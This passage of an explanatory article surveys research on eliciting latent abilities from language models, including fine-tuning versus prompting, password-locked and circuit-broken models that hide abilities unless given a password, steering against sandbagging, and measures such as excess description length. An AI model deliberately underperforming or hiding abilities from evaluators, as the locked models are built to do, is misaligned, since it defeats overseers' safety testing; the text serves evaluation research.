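A sentence in the prompt might also have conveyed the rule about "xxx", and the firm or the survey team could write one after looking at the errors. The written definitions barely changed GPT-4o's overall score, but nobody revised them after seeing its mistakes. Such a revision would also use labelled examples.

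### Extracting what patients say

Fodeh and colleagues set a harder task. They collected 1,137 messages and survey answers from patients and healthcare providers in the United States. For each message, a model had to find every relevant passage, copy it exactly, and assign it one of 8 codes and one of 26 sub-codes. The codes cover topics such as shared decisions and social circumstances, and one message can need several. The researchers tested four instruction-tuned models with zero, one and two examples, then fine-tuned each for ten epochs with a memory-saving form of LoRA.

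| F1 on sub-codes (%) | Zero-shot | One demonstration | Two demonstrations | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 43.7 | 49.2 | 51.2 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 20.8 | 36.1 | 38.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 13.2 | 24.0 | 27.6 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.0 | 14.3 | 17.3 | 72.0 |

The largest model led the smallest by 42 points before fine-tuning and by 9 afterwards. Fodeh and colleagues conclude that success depends more on training for the task than on model size.

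Some of the early difference between models arose because the prompted models often produced wordy, badly structured or cut-off output. With a minimal instruction, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored zero on both codes and sub-codes. A much longer instruction, with definitions, rules for telling similar labels apart and a strict output format, raised its scores to 47.1% and 20.8% respectively. The table uses this longer instruction throughout, so its zero-shot scores already reflect considerable work on the prompt.

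Fine-tuning helped the 70-billion-parameter model more on some sub-codes than on others. With two demonstrations, the model already scored 91.3% on greetings, and fine-tuning raised this to 99.5%. On passages about economic stability, the score rose from 36.0% to 85.7%. Three sub-codes stayed at zero before and after training. Fodeh and colleagues describe the sub-codes that stayed at or near zero as extremely rare. The main limit of teaching a convention through fine-tuning is that a model learns little about cases that hardly appear in its training set.

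### Equal models and equal numbers of examples

Two demonstrations can't illustrate 26 sub-codes, and the fine-tuned models had learned from a large set of annotated messages. By the counting rule of Perez and colleagues, this compares a very small number of labelled examples with a much larger one. The comparison shows whether annotating the messages was worth the effort, but not whether an example is more useful in training than in a prompt.

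Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) tried to answer that second question in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*. Earlier comparisons had often matched a small fine-tuned model with a much larger prompted one, as people commonly do with T5 and GPT-3 when reading the GPT-3 results. Some concluded that prompting generalises better to unfamiliar kinds of test question. Mosbach and colleagues used the same models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and the same number of examples for both methods.

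Under these conditions, the two methods generalised about equally well. Results for both varied widely with model size and the number of examples. Mosbach and colleagues report that the findings also held for Pythia, another family of models, and for fine-tuning with LoRA. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the result is now mainly useful as a lesson in how to compare the two methods. In the survey and the patient study, fine-tuning had large advantages but also used many more examples, so those advantages can't be credited to the method alone.

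### Losses outside the training domain

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score on one test and lower it on a closely related one. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) trained models to grade other models' answers from 1 to 5 in English, Spanish and Basque. They started with 100,000 graded answers in English, had a model translate them, and used full fine-tuning for three epochs.

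The trained models were tested on two benchmarks. RECON resembles the training data, because in both a GPT model wrote answers meant to deserve a particular grade. In FLASK, people graded the answers. The table shows how closely the grades given by two versions of Latxa, a Llama model adapted to Basque, correlated with the reference grades, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Correlation with reference grades | 70B zero-shot | 70B fine-tuned | 8B zero-shot | 8B fine-tuned |
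|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECON, English | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| RECON, Spanish | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| RECON, Basque | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| FLASK, English | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| FLASK, Spanish | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| FLASK, Basque | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

In all three languages, the larger model improved on RECON but got worse on FLASK. (Some of these figures differ in the paper's other tables, but the larger model gets worse on FLASK there too.) The smaller model's correlations rose on both benchmarks, so Zubiaga and colleagues write that fine-tuning helps small models even outside the training domain. But although the smaller model ranked the FLASK answers better, its grades moved further from the human ones in two languages. Its average squared error rose from 3.2 to 3.8 in English and from 2.9 to 4.2 in Spanish.

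With every epoch, the larger model gave more answers the top grade. On FLASK, it got slightly better at judging whether an answer was concise and readable, but clearly worse at judging whether it was logical and factually correct. Zubiaga and colleagues suggest that a small model lacks the knowledge to grade well and benefits from any related training, while a large one already grades fairly well and picks up a bias from it. The bias may also be a grading convention in the training data, which the model applied to answers that people had graded by other standards.

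A tester who had only the fine-tuned model would have underestimated how well the 70-billion-parameter model can grade on FLASK. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always elicit the best score, so testers have to consider the zero-shot score too.

### Fine-tuning as a test of hidden abilities

An evaluator who uses fine-tuning to look for an ability needs to know how often the method misses one the model has. This is hard to measure on an ordinary model because nobody knows for certain which abilities it has. Researchers therefore test the method on password-locked models, which they have trained to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and researchers check whether the model can reach that score without the password after fine-tuning.

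Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, ran this test mostly on models of about 7 billion parameters. Their main tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining what is wrong with code, and MMLU's multiple-choice questions. With good training examples, fine-tuning brought scores close to those the models reached when given the password, on every task except explaining faulty code.

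The number of examples needed depended on the length of the answers. On the tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples did little better than four. MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, required a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a written solution gives the model more information than a single letter does, and is harder to memorise.

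The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, scores rose above Llama's own but often stayed far below the score with the password, however many answers they used. They point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and that such a test could miss much of what the newer model can do.

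Training on correct examples could also fall short. Accurate reference explanations of faulty code left a large performance gap, probably because the locked model couldn't imitate them well. Explanations from a strong version of the same model nearly closed the gap.

Training on examples from one area often helped in others. Training on one part of the mathematics problems recovered performance on the rest, but results on MMLU varied by subject. Where the researchers had no good examples but could check answers, reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and explaining faulty code. It worked much less well in mathematics when the locked model almost never solved a problem without the password, because there were then hardly any correct answers to reward.

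In a control experiment, training on a weak model's poor answers slightly raised scores on two of the four tasks, although it should have recovered nothing. Some of the recovery may therefore occur because any further training can disturb the lock. The gains were small compared with those from good examples.

### Which method works best

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with methods that need less compute. They tested password-locked models and a more resistant kind they call circuit-broken. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability in both kinds, but activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On programming, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the access to do it, and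 report that combining methods helps.

Later work has changed parts of this ranking. Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount to a model's internal activity. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) steered eleven password-locked models by instead setting one component of that activity to the value it has when the model answers honestly. On multiple-choice questions, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores, compared with 90% to 103% for fine-tuning. But the researchers took the honest values from runs with the password, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. When they estimated the direction of the edit without the password, on one small model, they recovered only about 28% of the gap.

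Whether demonstrations or fine-tuning works better also varies. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on altered Mistral models from the Elicitation Game. The table, from November 2026, shows accuracy after each method, not the share of the hidden ability recovered. In the "prefilled answer" row, the tester starts the model's reply with a phrase that commits it to giving the correct answer. The fine-tuning figures are averages over five runs, shown with the spread between runs.

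| Accuracy (%) | Locked, base | Locked, instruction-tuned | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five demonstrations | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Prefilled answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 39.2 ± 11.9 | 21.5 ± 11.0 | 55.2 ± 5.2 | 34.0 ± 10.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 ± 17.1 | 17.8 ± 4.2 | 58.4 ± 2.3 | 29.4 ± 10.7 |

Five demonstrations beat LoRA by 19 points on the locked base model, but LoRA beat five demonstrations by 28 points on the circuit-broken base model. The instruction-tuned pair shows the same reversal, although LoRA's lead on the circuit-broken model is smaller than the spread between runs. Prefilling the answer did best of all on the circuit-broken base model, so the table doesn't show that circuit-broken models need training.

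The training data explain some of this. All the training examples came from a pool of 400 MMLU questions. The study fine-tuned on only four examples in its main experiments and doesn't give a separate number for this table. If it also used four here, the poor results on the locked models are unsurprising, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred examples for multiple-choice questions. The examples may also have covered different subjects from the test, because Le and colleagues used questions about hazardous knowledge when they tested the locked models from the same source.

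A small training set can't explain why the same kind of fine-tuning worked so well on the circuit-broken base model. Le and colleagues built their own circuit-broken model, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of its gap. Models altered by the same general method can evidently respond very differently to fine-tuning.

Whether demonstrations or LoRA worked better also varied between unaltered models in the main experiments of Niyigaba and colleagues, where a prompt gave each model a reason to answer wrongly. On MMLU, five demonstrations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 27% to 73%, while LoRA with four examples reached 57%. For a 24-billion-parameter Mistral, five demonstrations lowered accuracy from 24% to 16%, while LoRA raised it to 65%. Here again the demonstrations conflicted with an instruction, and they had opposite effects on the two models. The two methods used almost the same number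 of examples, so the number of examples can't explain the difference.

Fine-tuning results varied much less between runs when there were more training examples. Full fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B on four examples averaged 64%, with a spread of 19 points between runs, while training on sixteen averaged 74%, with a spread of 2 points. An evaluator who trains only once on four examples could easily misjudge what a model can do.

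The measured gain also depends on how answers are scored. On the circuit-broken model from the Elicitation Game, the steering method of Le and colleagues seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they compared the probabilities of the answer letters. When the model wrote freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the method recovered 35% of the gap when only coherent correct answers were counted.

### How far altered models resemble ordinary ones

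Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why an ability that is hard to elicit from an ordinary model may behave differently from one that researchers have locked behind a password. An ordinary model's failure may depend on context in more complicated ways than a lock, which can be a simple rule based on the password. Their models had also been trained specifically on the hidden task, which may have made good answers unusually easy to elicit. They expect fine-tuning to need more examples when a model underperforms for benign reasons, such as never having been trained on the task in that form.

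How a lock is created also seems to affect how easily it can be undone. In a toy experiment with very small models, Greenblatt and colleagues found that locks present from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to undo as locks added at the end. Le and colleagues found that an internal edit derived from models told to underperform recovered almost nothing in models trained to do so. They leave open whether any of their results would apply to a model that came to underperform on its own.

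These experiments are therefore best at exposing weak methods. If a method can't recover an ability that is certainly present, an evaluator shouldn't rely on its failure as evidence that another model lacks an ability. Success is harder to generalize, because a locked model was built to have the ability and an ordinary model may not have it. No model has the firm's codes, for example, until the firm supplies them. When fine-tuning raises an ordinary model's score, there is no password score to compare it with, and the training may have taught the model something it couldn't do before.

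## Telling a drawn-out ability from a newly taught one

Suppose two models each get 5% of long multiplications right zero-shot. The first can multiply but usually misinterprets the prompt, while the second can't multiply at all. An evaluator fine-tunes both on a few thousand solved multiplications, and both then score 90%. The two models have the same scores as each other before and after training, but the training drew out an ability the first model already had and taught the second a new one.

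With an ordinary model, unlike a password-locked one, researchers have to infer whether an ability was drawn out or newly taught. The difference matters for safety because someone with a few examples and little computing power may be able to draw out a dangerous ability the model already has, whereas teaching a new one takes more data.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as raising the probability of behaviours a model can already reach, and creation as widening the set of behaviours it can reach. Knowing the training method isn't enough to tell the two apart, because supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each do either.

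### Learning measured in bits

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, suggest measuring how much information a model takes from its training examples. A model that already has the ability should need very little.

The measure relies on a link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the correct label probability $p$, an ideal code based on the model's predictions needs $-\log_2 p$ bits to transmit that label. A label with probability 1/2 needs 1 bit, and one with probability 1/16 needs 4 bits. This number of bits is the ordinary fine-tuning loss in different units. The code B2 in the earlier example, with a probability of 0.2, had a loss of 1.61, which is 2.3 bits.

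Suppose Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have an exact copy. Both have the original model, the training inputs and the same training program, but only Alice has the labels. Sending the labels one at a time takes fewer bits than sending billions of weights. Alice encodes the first label using the original model's predictions, and Bob decodes it. Both then train their copies on that example, and Alice encodes the next label using the updated model. As the model improves, the labels take fewer bits to send.

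Some of the cost never goes away, because even the trained model can't predict every label with certainty. Donoway and colleagues estimate this remainder from the average loss of the final model on new test examples, and subtract it once for each training example. What is left is the excess description length, or EDL:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 P_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i) \;-\; n L_{\text{test}}.$$

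Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the input and label of example $i$, $P_{i-1}$ is the model's prediction after training on the first $i-1$ examples, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final test loss in bits.

Take a case with four training examples:

| Training example | Probability of the correct label before training on it | Cost (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 |

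Encoding the four labels takes 8 bits. If the final test loss is 1 bit, the remainder is 4 × 1 = 4 bits, and the EDL is 8 − 4 = 4 bits. Another thousand examples at 1 bit each would add 1,000 bits to both the total and the remainder, so the EDL would still be 4 bits. The total would rise from 8 bits to 1,008, so it is a poor measure of learning on its own.

A second model might also start at 4 bits per label and end at 1, but need 4,000 examples to get there, with the bits per label falling in a straight line. The average is 2.5 bits per label, so encoding the labels takes 10,000 bits and the EDL is 10,000 − 4,000 = 6,000 bits. The second model absorbed 6,000 bits to make the same improvement that the first made with 4. Donoway and colleagues would count the first result as a sign of elicitation and the second as a sign of teaching.

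The sum covers only the first pass through the data. Alice sends nothing more in later epochs, but the model can still learn more from labels it has already seen, which lowers the test loss and so raises the EDL. Training for too long can instead raise the test loss and lower the EDL. The EDL can even be negative if the final model predicts new examples worse than it did earlier in training.

### What the measure gives in simple cases

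Donoway and colleagues use several toy models to show how EDL behaves. In one, every label is a coin flip, so each takes 1 bit to encode however many the model has already seen. The test loss is also 1 bit, so the expected EDL is zero. Memorising the training labels doesn't help the model, because the sum counts each label before the model trains on it, and memorised labels don't help it predict the test labels.

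The result assumes that the model initially spreads its probability over the permitted labels. A base model that expects some other kind of text would first have to learn which labels are permitted, as models seem to do from random labels in a prompt. Its EDL would be above zero even though there was no rule to learn.

Another toy model shows how a single example can be enough. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to eight rules, each of which predicts a different label for the first question. The correct label provides 3 bits of information and eliminates seven of the rules. If the remaining rule determines every answer, those 3 bits are enough for the model to answer every later question correctly. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all reasonable answers. The model can already produce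 all three, and one example shows which kind of answer the task calls for.

They also argue that a yes-or-no label can carry many bits about which rule applies. This is possible when the label is surprising. If seven of the eight rules predict "yes" and the answer is "no", that answer provides 3 bits and leaves only one rule. But this happens one time in eight, and on average the question provides only about half a bit. No yes-or-no label can provide more than 1 bit on average. Elicitation still takes few labels in this toy model because there are few rules to choose between and the chosen one applies to every question.

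A taught task looks different when it has many separate parts. Donoway and colleagues model learning such a task as collecting one of each coupon. Suppose the invented firm's messages fall equally under its twelve codes, one example is enough to learn a code, and learning a code saves 3 bits on each later message of that kind. The EDL per training example is then about 0.4 bits with three examples, nearly 1 bit with twenty, and 0.3 bits with 120. It rises at first because each new code makes more of the test messages predictable, then falls because most further examples repeat codes the model already knows. Donoway and colleagues expect it to fall from the start in elicitation.

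Format complicates this pattern because a model usually learns the form of the answer within a few examples, well before it learns how to find the answer. The EDL per example can jump early, drop once the model has learned the format, and rise again as the ability develops. An evaluator who stops after the drop could mistake a taught task for an elicited one. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens that contain the answer, or first familiarizing the model with the format through demonstrations or instruction tuning.

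EDL can also be small when the model has learned something important but rare. If late refunds make up 1% of the firm's messages and the right rule saves 3 bits on each, learning it lowers the average loss by only 0.03 bits per message. EDL would also be small for a dangerous ability that matters in only a few test questions.

### Experiments on real models

*Bits That Count*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies EDL to real fine-tuning on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In a preview of these companion experiments, Donoway and colleagues list the models as Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 14 billion) and TinyStories-1B, named after a dataset of simple children's stories.

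Models needed orders of magnitude less information to reach a comparable score on elicited tasks than on taught ones. In many cases, a few bits from one example brought out much of the model's best performance. As predicted, the EDL per token fell steadily with more data in elicitation and rose at first in teaching.

Calling a task "elicited" just because it needed few bits would be circular, so the researchers tested the distinction by changing what a model knew. They first taught models a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then measured EDL on a task that required it. The task needed about 10 to 100 times less information than it did without the earlier training, and its pattern changed from that of teaching to that of elicitation. Since the earlier training was the only planned difference, this is good evidence that EDL depends on what a model already knows.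 In another control, they shuffled the labels, and EDL fell to almost zero.

The experiments also measured how much information a small adapter such as LoRA can hold before it does worse than full fine-tuning. Performance began to suffer at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter in elicitation, but only above 1 bit per parameter in teaching. The LoRA described earlier for a single square matrix has 65,536 parameters, so by these figures its limit would be roughly 700 to 6,600 bits for an elicited task and above 65,000 for a taught one. Despite this lower limit, elicited tasks don't need larger adapters, because they involve so few bits in total. Donoway and colleagues have no theory that predicts these limits.

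### Training a handful of parameters

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, limits the information in a different way. The researchers picked some of a model's parameters at random, trained only those, and compared the score with that of full fine-tuning. They measured the share of the gap that the small update recovered:

$$\frac{S_{\text{few}} - S_{\text{before}}}{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{before}}}.$$

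If a model scored 62% before training and 90% after full fine-tuning, a score of 76% would mean it had recovered 50% of the gap. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Recovery followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained parameters increased. The pattern held across task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models, and also when the models used more computing power to answer.

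If each parameter takes up 16 bits, 100 of them hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, which is probably too little to store a complicated new skill. But "up to half" is the best case, and part of any such gap may come from the format of the answers, which takes very little information to fix. The result would be most informative for gaps that remain even with a lenient answer parser.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on school arithmetic. The model reached 91% on GSM8K with only 13 trained parameters, which take up 26 bytes, about as much as 26 letters of text. On harder mathematics benchmarks, including AIME, they recovered 90% of the improvement while training a thousandth of the usual number of parameters.

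Qwen2.5 models are good at school arithmetic before any such training, so only part of the 91% final score is a gain. Still, the 26 bytes can't contain a method for solving word problems, so the original weights must contain most of what the model needs. Even so, the ability wasn't easy to find, because the training program had to search for the right values by having the model attempt problems and checking the answers.

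### Models trained on their own labels

Instead of limiting the information, researchers can provide no correct answers at all. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had base models label a set of examples and then fine-tuned each model on its own labels. If a model improves at the task, the knowledge behind the improvement can't have come from outside labels.

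Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for labels that fit together. It scores a set of labels by

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \ln P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{the other labelled examples}) - I.$$

The first part measures how well the model can predict each label when given the others as demonstrations. The second, $I$, counts contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same sum correct. Without $I$, the program could often get a high score by giving every example the same label. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

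The search starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. At each step, the program picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if $U$ rises. To allow early mistakes to be corrected, it sometimes also keeps a change that lowers $U$, but less often as the search goes on.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues used Llama 3.1 base models, with 8 billion parameters for the mathematics task and 70 billion for the other two. The models judged whether a solution to a GSM8K mathematics problem was correct, whether an answer to a TruthfulQA question about common misconceptions was true, and which of two replies in the Alpaca dataset was more helpful and harmless. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning on about 2,000 to 2,600 examples labelled in different ways.

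| Accuracy (%) | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |

For the first two tasks, the reference labels are the correct answers. For Alpaca, each reference label is one person's judgment, while each test label is the majority view of four people. This may be why the model's own labels did better. Zero-shot accuracy was often no better than chance. On another task, identifying which of two blog posts a man wrote, the method reached about 80%, as high as with correct labels, while five human annotators averaged 60%.

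The model's own labels also worked better than correct labels with the same number of random errors added. So the models' tolerance for some wrong labels can't fully explain the gains. Wen, Ankner and colleagues suspect that the errors in the model's own labels fit its understanding of the task better than random errors do.

They also tested a task that should be impossible without outside information. The model was given pairs of poems and told only to judge which was better, but the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model did no better than guessing. It should fail on the firm's codes in the same way.

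The method also worked on a much larger scale. Wen, Ankner and colleagues had the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of replies. They used these labels to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then used the reward model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant's scores from a separate reward model matched those of an assistant trained with high-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

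### How much the self-training result shows

A follow-up on the same datasets, *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, suggests that most of the gain on these tasks requires little more than making the task clear. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that few-shot prompts with random labels already recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many correct demonstrations. They then had the model label examples over several rounds, using its answers from each round as demonstrations in the next, and removed contradictions between rounds. This recovered 83% to 100% of the gap, and 91% to 99% when they fine-tuned on the labels.

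The original prompts ended with a space, which led Llama models to predict a number next, and this may explain some of the original gap. Removing the space improved the zero-shot score slightly and the score with random demonstrations by more. On the blog task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured a zero-shot accuracy of about 75%, compared with the 65% reported earlier, though they aren't sure that the prompt explains the difference.

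The TruthfulQA result also depends more on outside answers than it seems, because its consistency rule used the correct labels to decide which answers to a question had to share a label. The rule didn't reveal whether a group was true or false, but a model that correctly labelled one obviously false answer could get the rest of the group right too. Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the search. With the published program, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. These problems don't undermine the broader finding, since Shrivastava and colleagues' simpler methods also came close to correct labels on GSM8K and Alpaca, where the rule doesn't use the answers.

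The most useful result for separating elicitation from teaching came when Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Fine-tuning on correct labels gained roughly another 10 points, while training on the models' own labels mostly brought no gain or made performance collapse. They conclude that larger training runs probably teach the model something new. That seems right, although part of the gain could come from learning the labelling habits of the people who made the dataset, which are new information but hardly a new ability.

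A model may still have an ability that self-training fails to draw out. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested related methods on harder datasets, mostly without fine-tuning the models. When asked to judge whether political statements were true, most methods sorted them by political leaning, even though the prompt clearly specified what to look for. The methods often got worse when almost all the examples had the same label, as in a search for rare malicious commands. They also often assigned as much confidence to political opinions as to sums. One method marked every politically liberal answer as correct. No method did well on all of these problems, and an evaluator without correct answers for comparison might not notice the failures.

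### Whether there is a boundary at all

One objection to EDL is that it depends on the training program as well as the model. Suppose the evaluator in the four-label example trains the model more slowly, so that the labels take 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 bits to encode. The final test loss is still 1 bit, but the EDL rises from 4 bits to 20 − 8 = 12, even though the model started with the same ability.

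Donoway and colleagues call this dependence "not a defect but a feature", because training methods differ in how efficiently they extract information. They recommend using the same method when comparing models or tasks. That makes comparisons fair, but a figure in bits still describes the model together with a training method. A high EDL might mean that the model lacked the ability, or that the method was bad at drawing it out.

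Morris and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning did to reach the same score. One possible reason is that supervised fine-tuning also trains the model to reproduce the wording of a written solution, while the reward in reinforcement learning depends only on whether the answer is correct. Update size is a different measure from EDL, which Donoway and colleagues have not yet extended to reinforcement learning. But a factor of 100 to 1,000 is at least as large as the drop in information that *Bits That Count* attributes to teaching the skill beforehand.

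*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) avoids this dependence in principle. It defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score, and measures how much shorter that program becomes when it can use a given model. In tests on mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions, programs of a few kilobytes sometimes got strong performance from a pre-trained model. Often, though, a pre-trained model needed megabytes or gigabytes, and further training reduced this to less than a kilobyte. Researchers can't try every program and can only report the shortest they have found, so in practice the estimate still depends on the methods they tried.

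A more basic objection is that a model can learn something new from very little information. The clerks' rule on late refunds (billing or delivery) is a single bit that the firm has to supply, yet learning it looks like elicitation when measured by EDL. Donoway and colleagues partly accept this, since in their toy model an example that picks out the right rule counts as elicitation. They also stress that EDL measures improvement in prediction rather than understanding, and can't show how the improvement came about. Conversely, a model that memorises a long list of arbitrary codes has a high EDL even though it has gained only facts and no new skill.

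This distinction may not matter much for safety. If one example is enough to make a model useful for something dangerous, the risk is the same whether the example drew out a method the model had already learned or taught it the last part it lacked. The distinction matters more to a researcher who wants to know what the model learned in its original training.

The distinction may also be one of degree. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tracked models as they learned the identifiers of terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard list of the signs of disease. Models learned identifiers they had some latent knowledge of at a rate of 21.1% per epoch, and the others at 9.7%. They stopped improving on the first group by epoch 10, but continued improving on the second until epoch 20. The paper tentatively suggests that fine-tuning strengthens a weak association in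 the first group rather than building one from nothing. An identifier with a probability of 1 in 16 takes 4 bits to encode and one with a probability of 1 in 16,000 takes about 14, with no point between them at which the model begins to know the identifier.

Donoway and colleagues' coupon model produces the learning patterns of both elicitation and teaching from one formula. This weakens a reply they could make, that the two differ in the pattern of learning as well as in the number of bits. If one piece is missing, the EDL per example falls from the first example. With twelve missing pieces it peaks at about 20 examples, and with 10,000 at about 18,000. A model that lacks three pieces out of 10,000 already has most of the ability and still has to be taught the rest.

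Defining elicitation by what a model can already reach has the same difficulty, because someone has to choose a cutoff, such as one success in a thousand attempts. Researchers who choose different cutoffs will describe the same gain differently, though they could still agree on how many examples, bits or attempts a given method needed to reach a given score.

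## How the gap changes comparisons between models

Suppose the invented firm has to choose between two models. With only an instruction, model A sorts 70% of the test messages correctly and model B sorts 62%. After the firm fine-tunes both on the same old messages, A scores 86% and B scores 91%. The elicitation gap is 16 points for A and 29 for B, so their order reverses. A zero-shot ranking predicts the ranking after fine-tuning only if the gap is about the same for every model.

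Gaps differ partly because "zero-shot" describes the prompt and not the model's history. The model may have met thousands of examples of the task in earlier training. This can happen in three ways:

- Leaked answers: the training text contains the benchmark's own test questions with their answers.
- Task contamination: the training text contains other examples of the same task, such as the benchmark's training set.
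- Training on the test task: developers deliberately use what they know about benchmarks when they train a model, for instance by adding multiple-choice questions to its training text.

Developers look for leaks by searching the training text for test questions. According to *BAITBENCH* (2026), exact matching misses paraphrased questions, and test data can also enter the training text through datasets derived from the benchmark.

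Developers can train a model on the test task even when they guard carefully against leaks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) used 1,535 training tasks to prepare a model to work at a computer's command line. Researchers compared all of them with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Such a check can find reused questions, but the model still gets practice at the kind of work that benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench measure.

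### Early evidence of task contamination

In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) tested 12 models from 2020 to 2023, including several versions of GPT-3, for signs that they had already trained on examples of the test tasks. For each model, they compared datasets released before its developer collected the training text with datasets released afterwards, checking whether the model beat a program that always gives the most common label. Across 16 classification datasets, the models were far more likely to beat this baseline on the older datasets. On tasks with no sign of contamination, they rarely beat it by a statistically significant margin, even with demonstrations in the prompt.

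Newer datasets might be harder. To guard against this, Li and Flanigan removed tasks known to be difficult for language models, and found no relation between a dataset's year and fine-tuned models' scores on it.

They also searched the fine-tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two models built on Meta's LLaMA. In all five cases where they found more than one example of a task, the fine-tuned model beat LLaMA on that task, by about 7 to 15 points. It did worse than LLaMA in 14 of the 18 cases where they found none. They found at most 33 examples of any task, so a small number of training examples may be enough to improve performance considerably.

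Another of Li and Flanigan's tests is less convincing. When models turned questions into database queries, the number of reference answers a model reproduced exactly had a correlation of 0.88 with its accuracy. They take this as strong evidence of contamination, but a model that is good at writing queries will also match more reference answers.

### Older and newer models after equal training

Training on the test task is harder to object to than training on leaked test data, because developers who add questions and answers to the training text usually want a model that answers questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) treat the practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and focus on how to compare models that have trained on the test task to different degrees.

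One study tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K, using five demonstrations, and compared models from before and after November 2023. Around that time, some developers began to report that they included instruction data in pretraining, and others that they chose their mix of training text by its effect on benchmark scores.

Newer models might also do better because developers trained them with more computing power. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated this compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and fitted

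$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r.$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is compute and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy starts to rise at the threshold $c_e$, at a rate given by $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the lead of newer models at equal compute.

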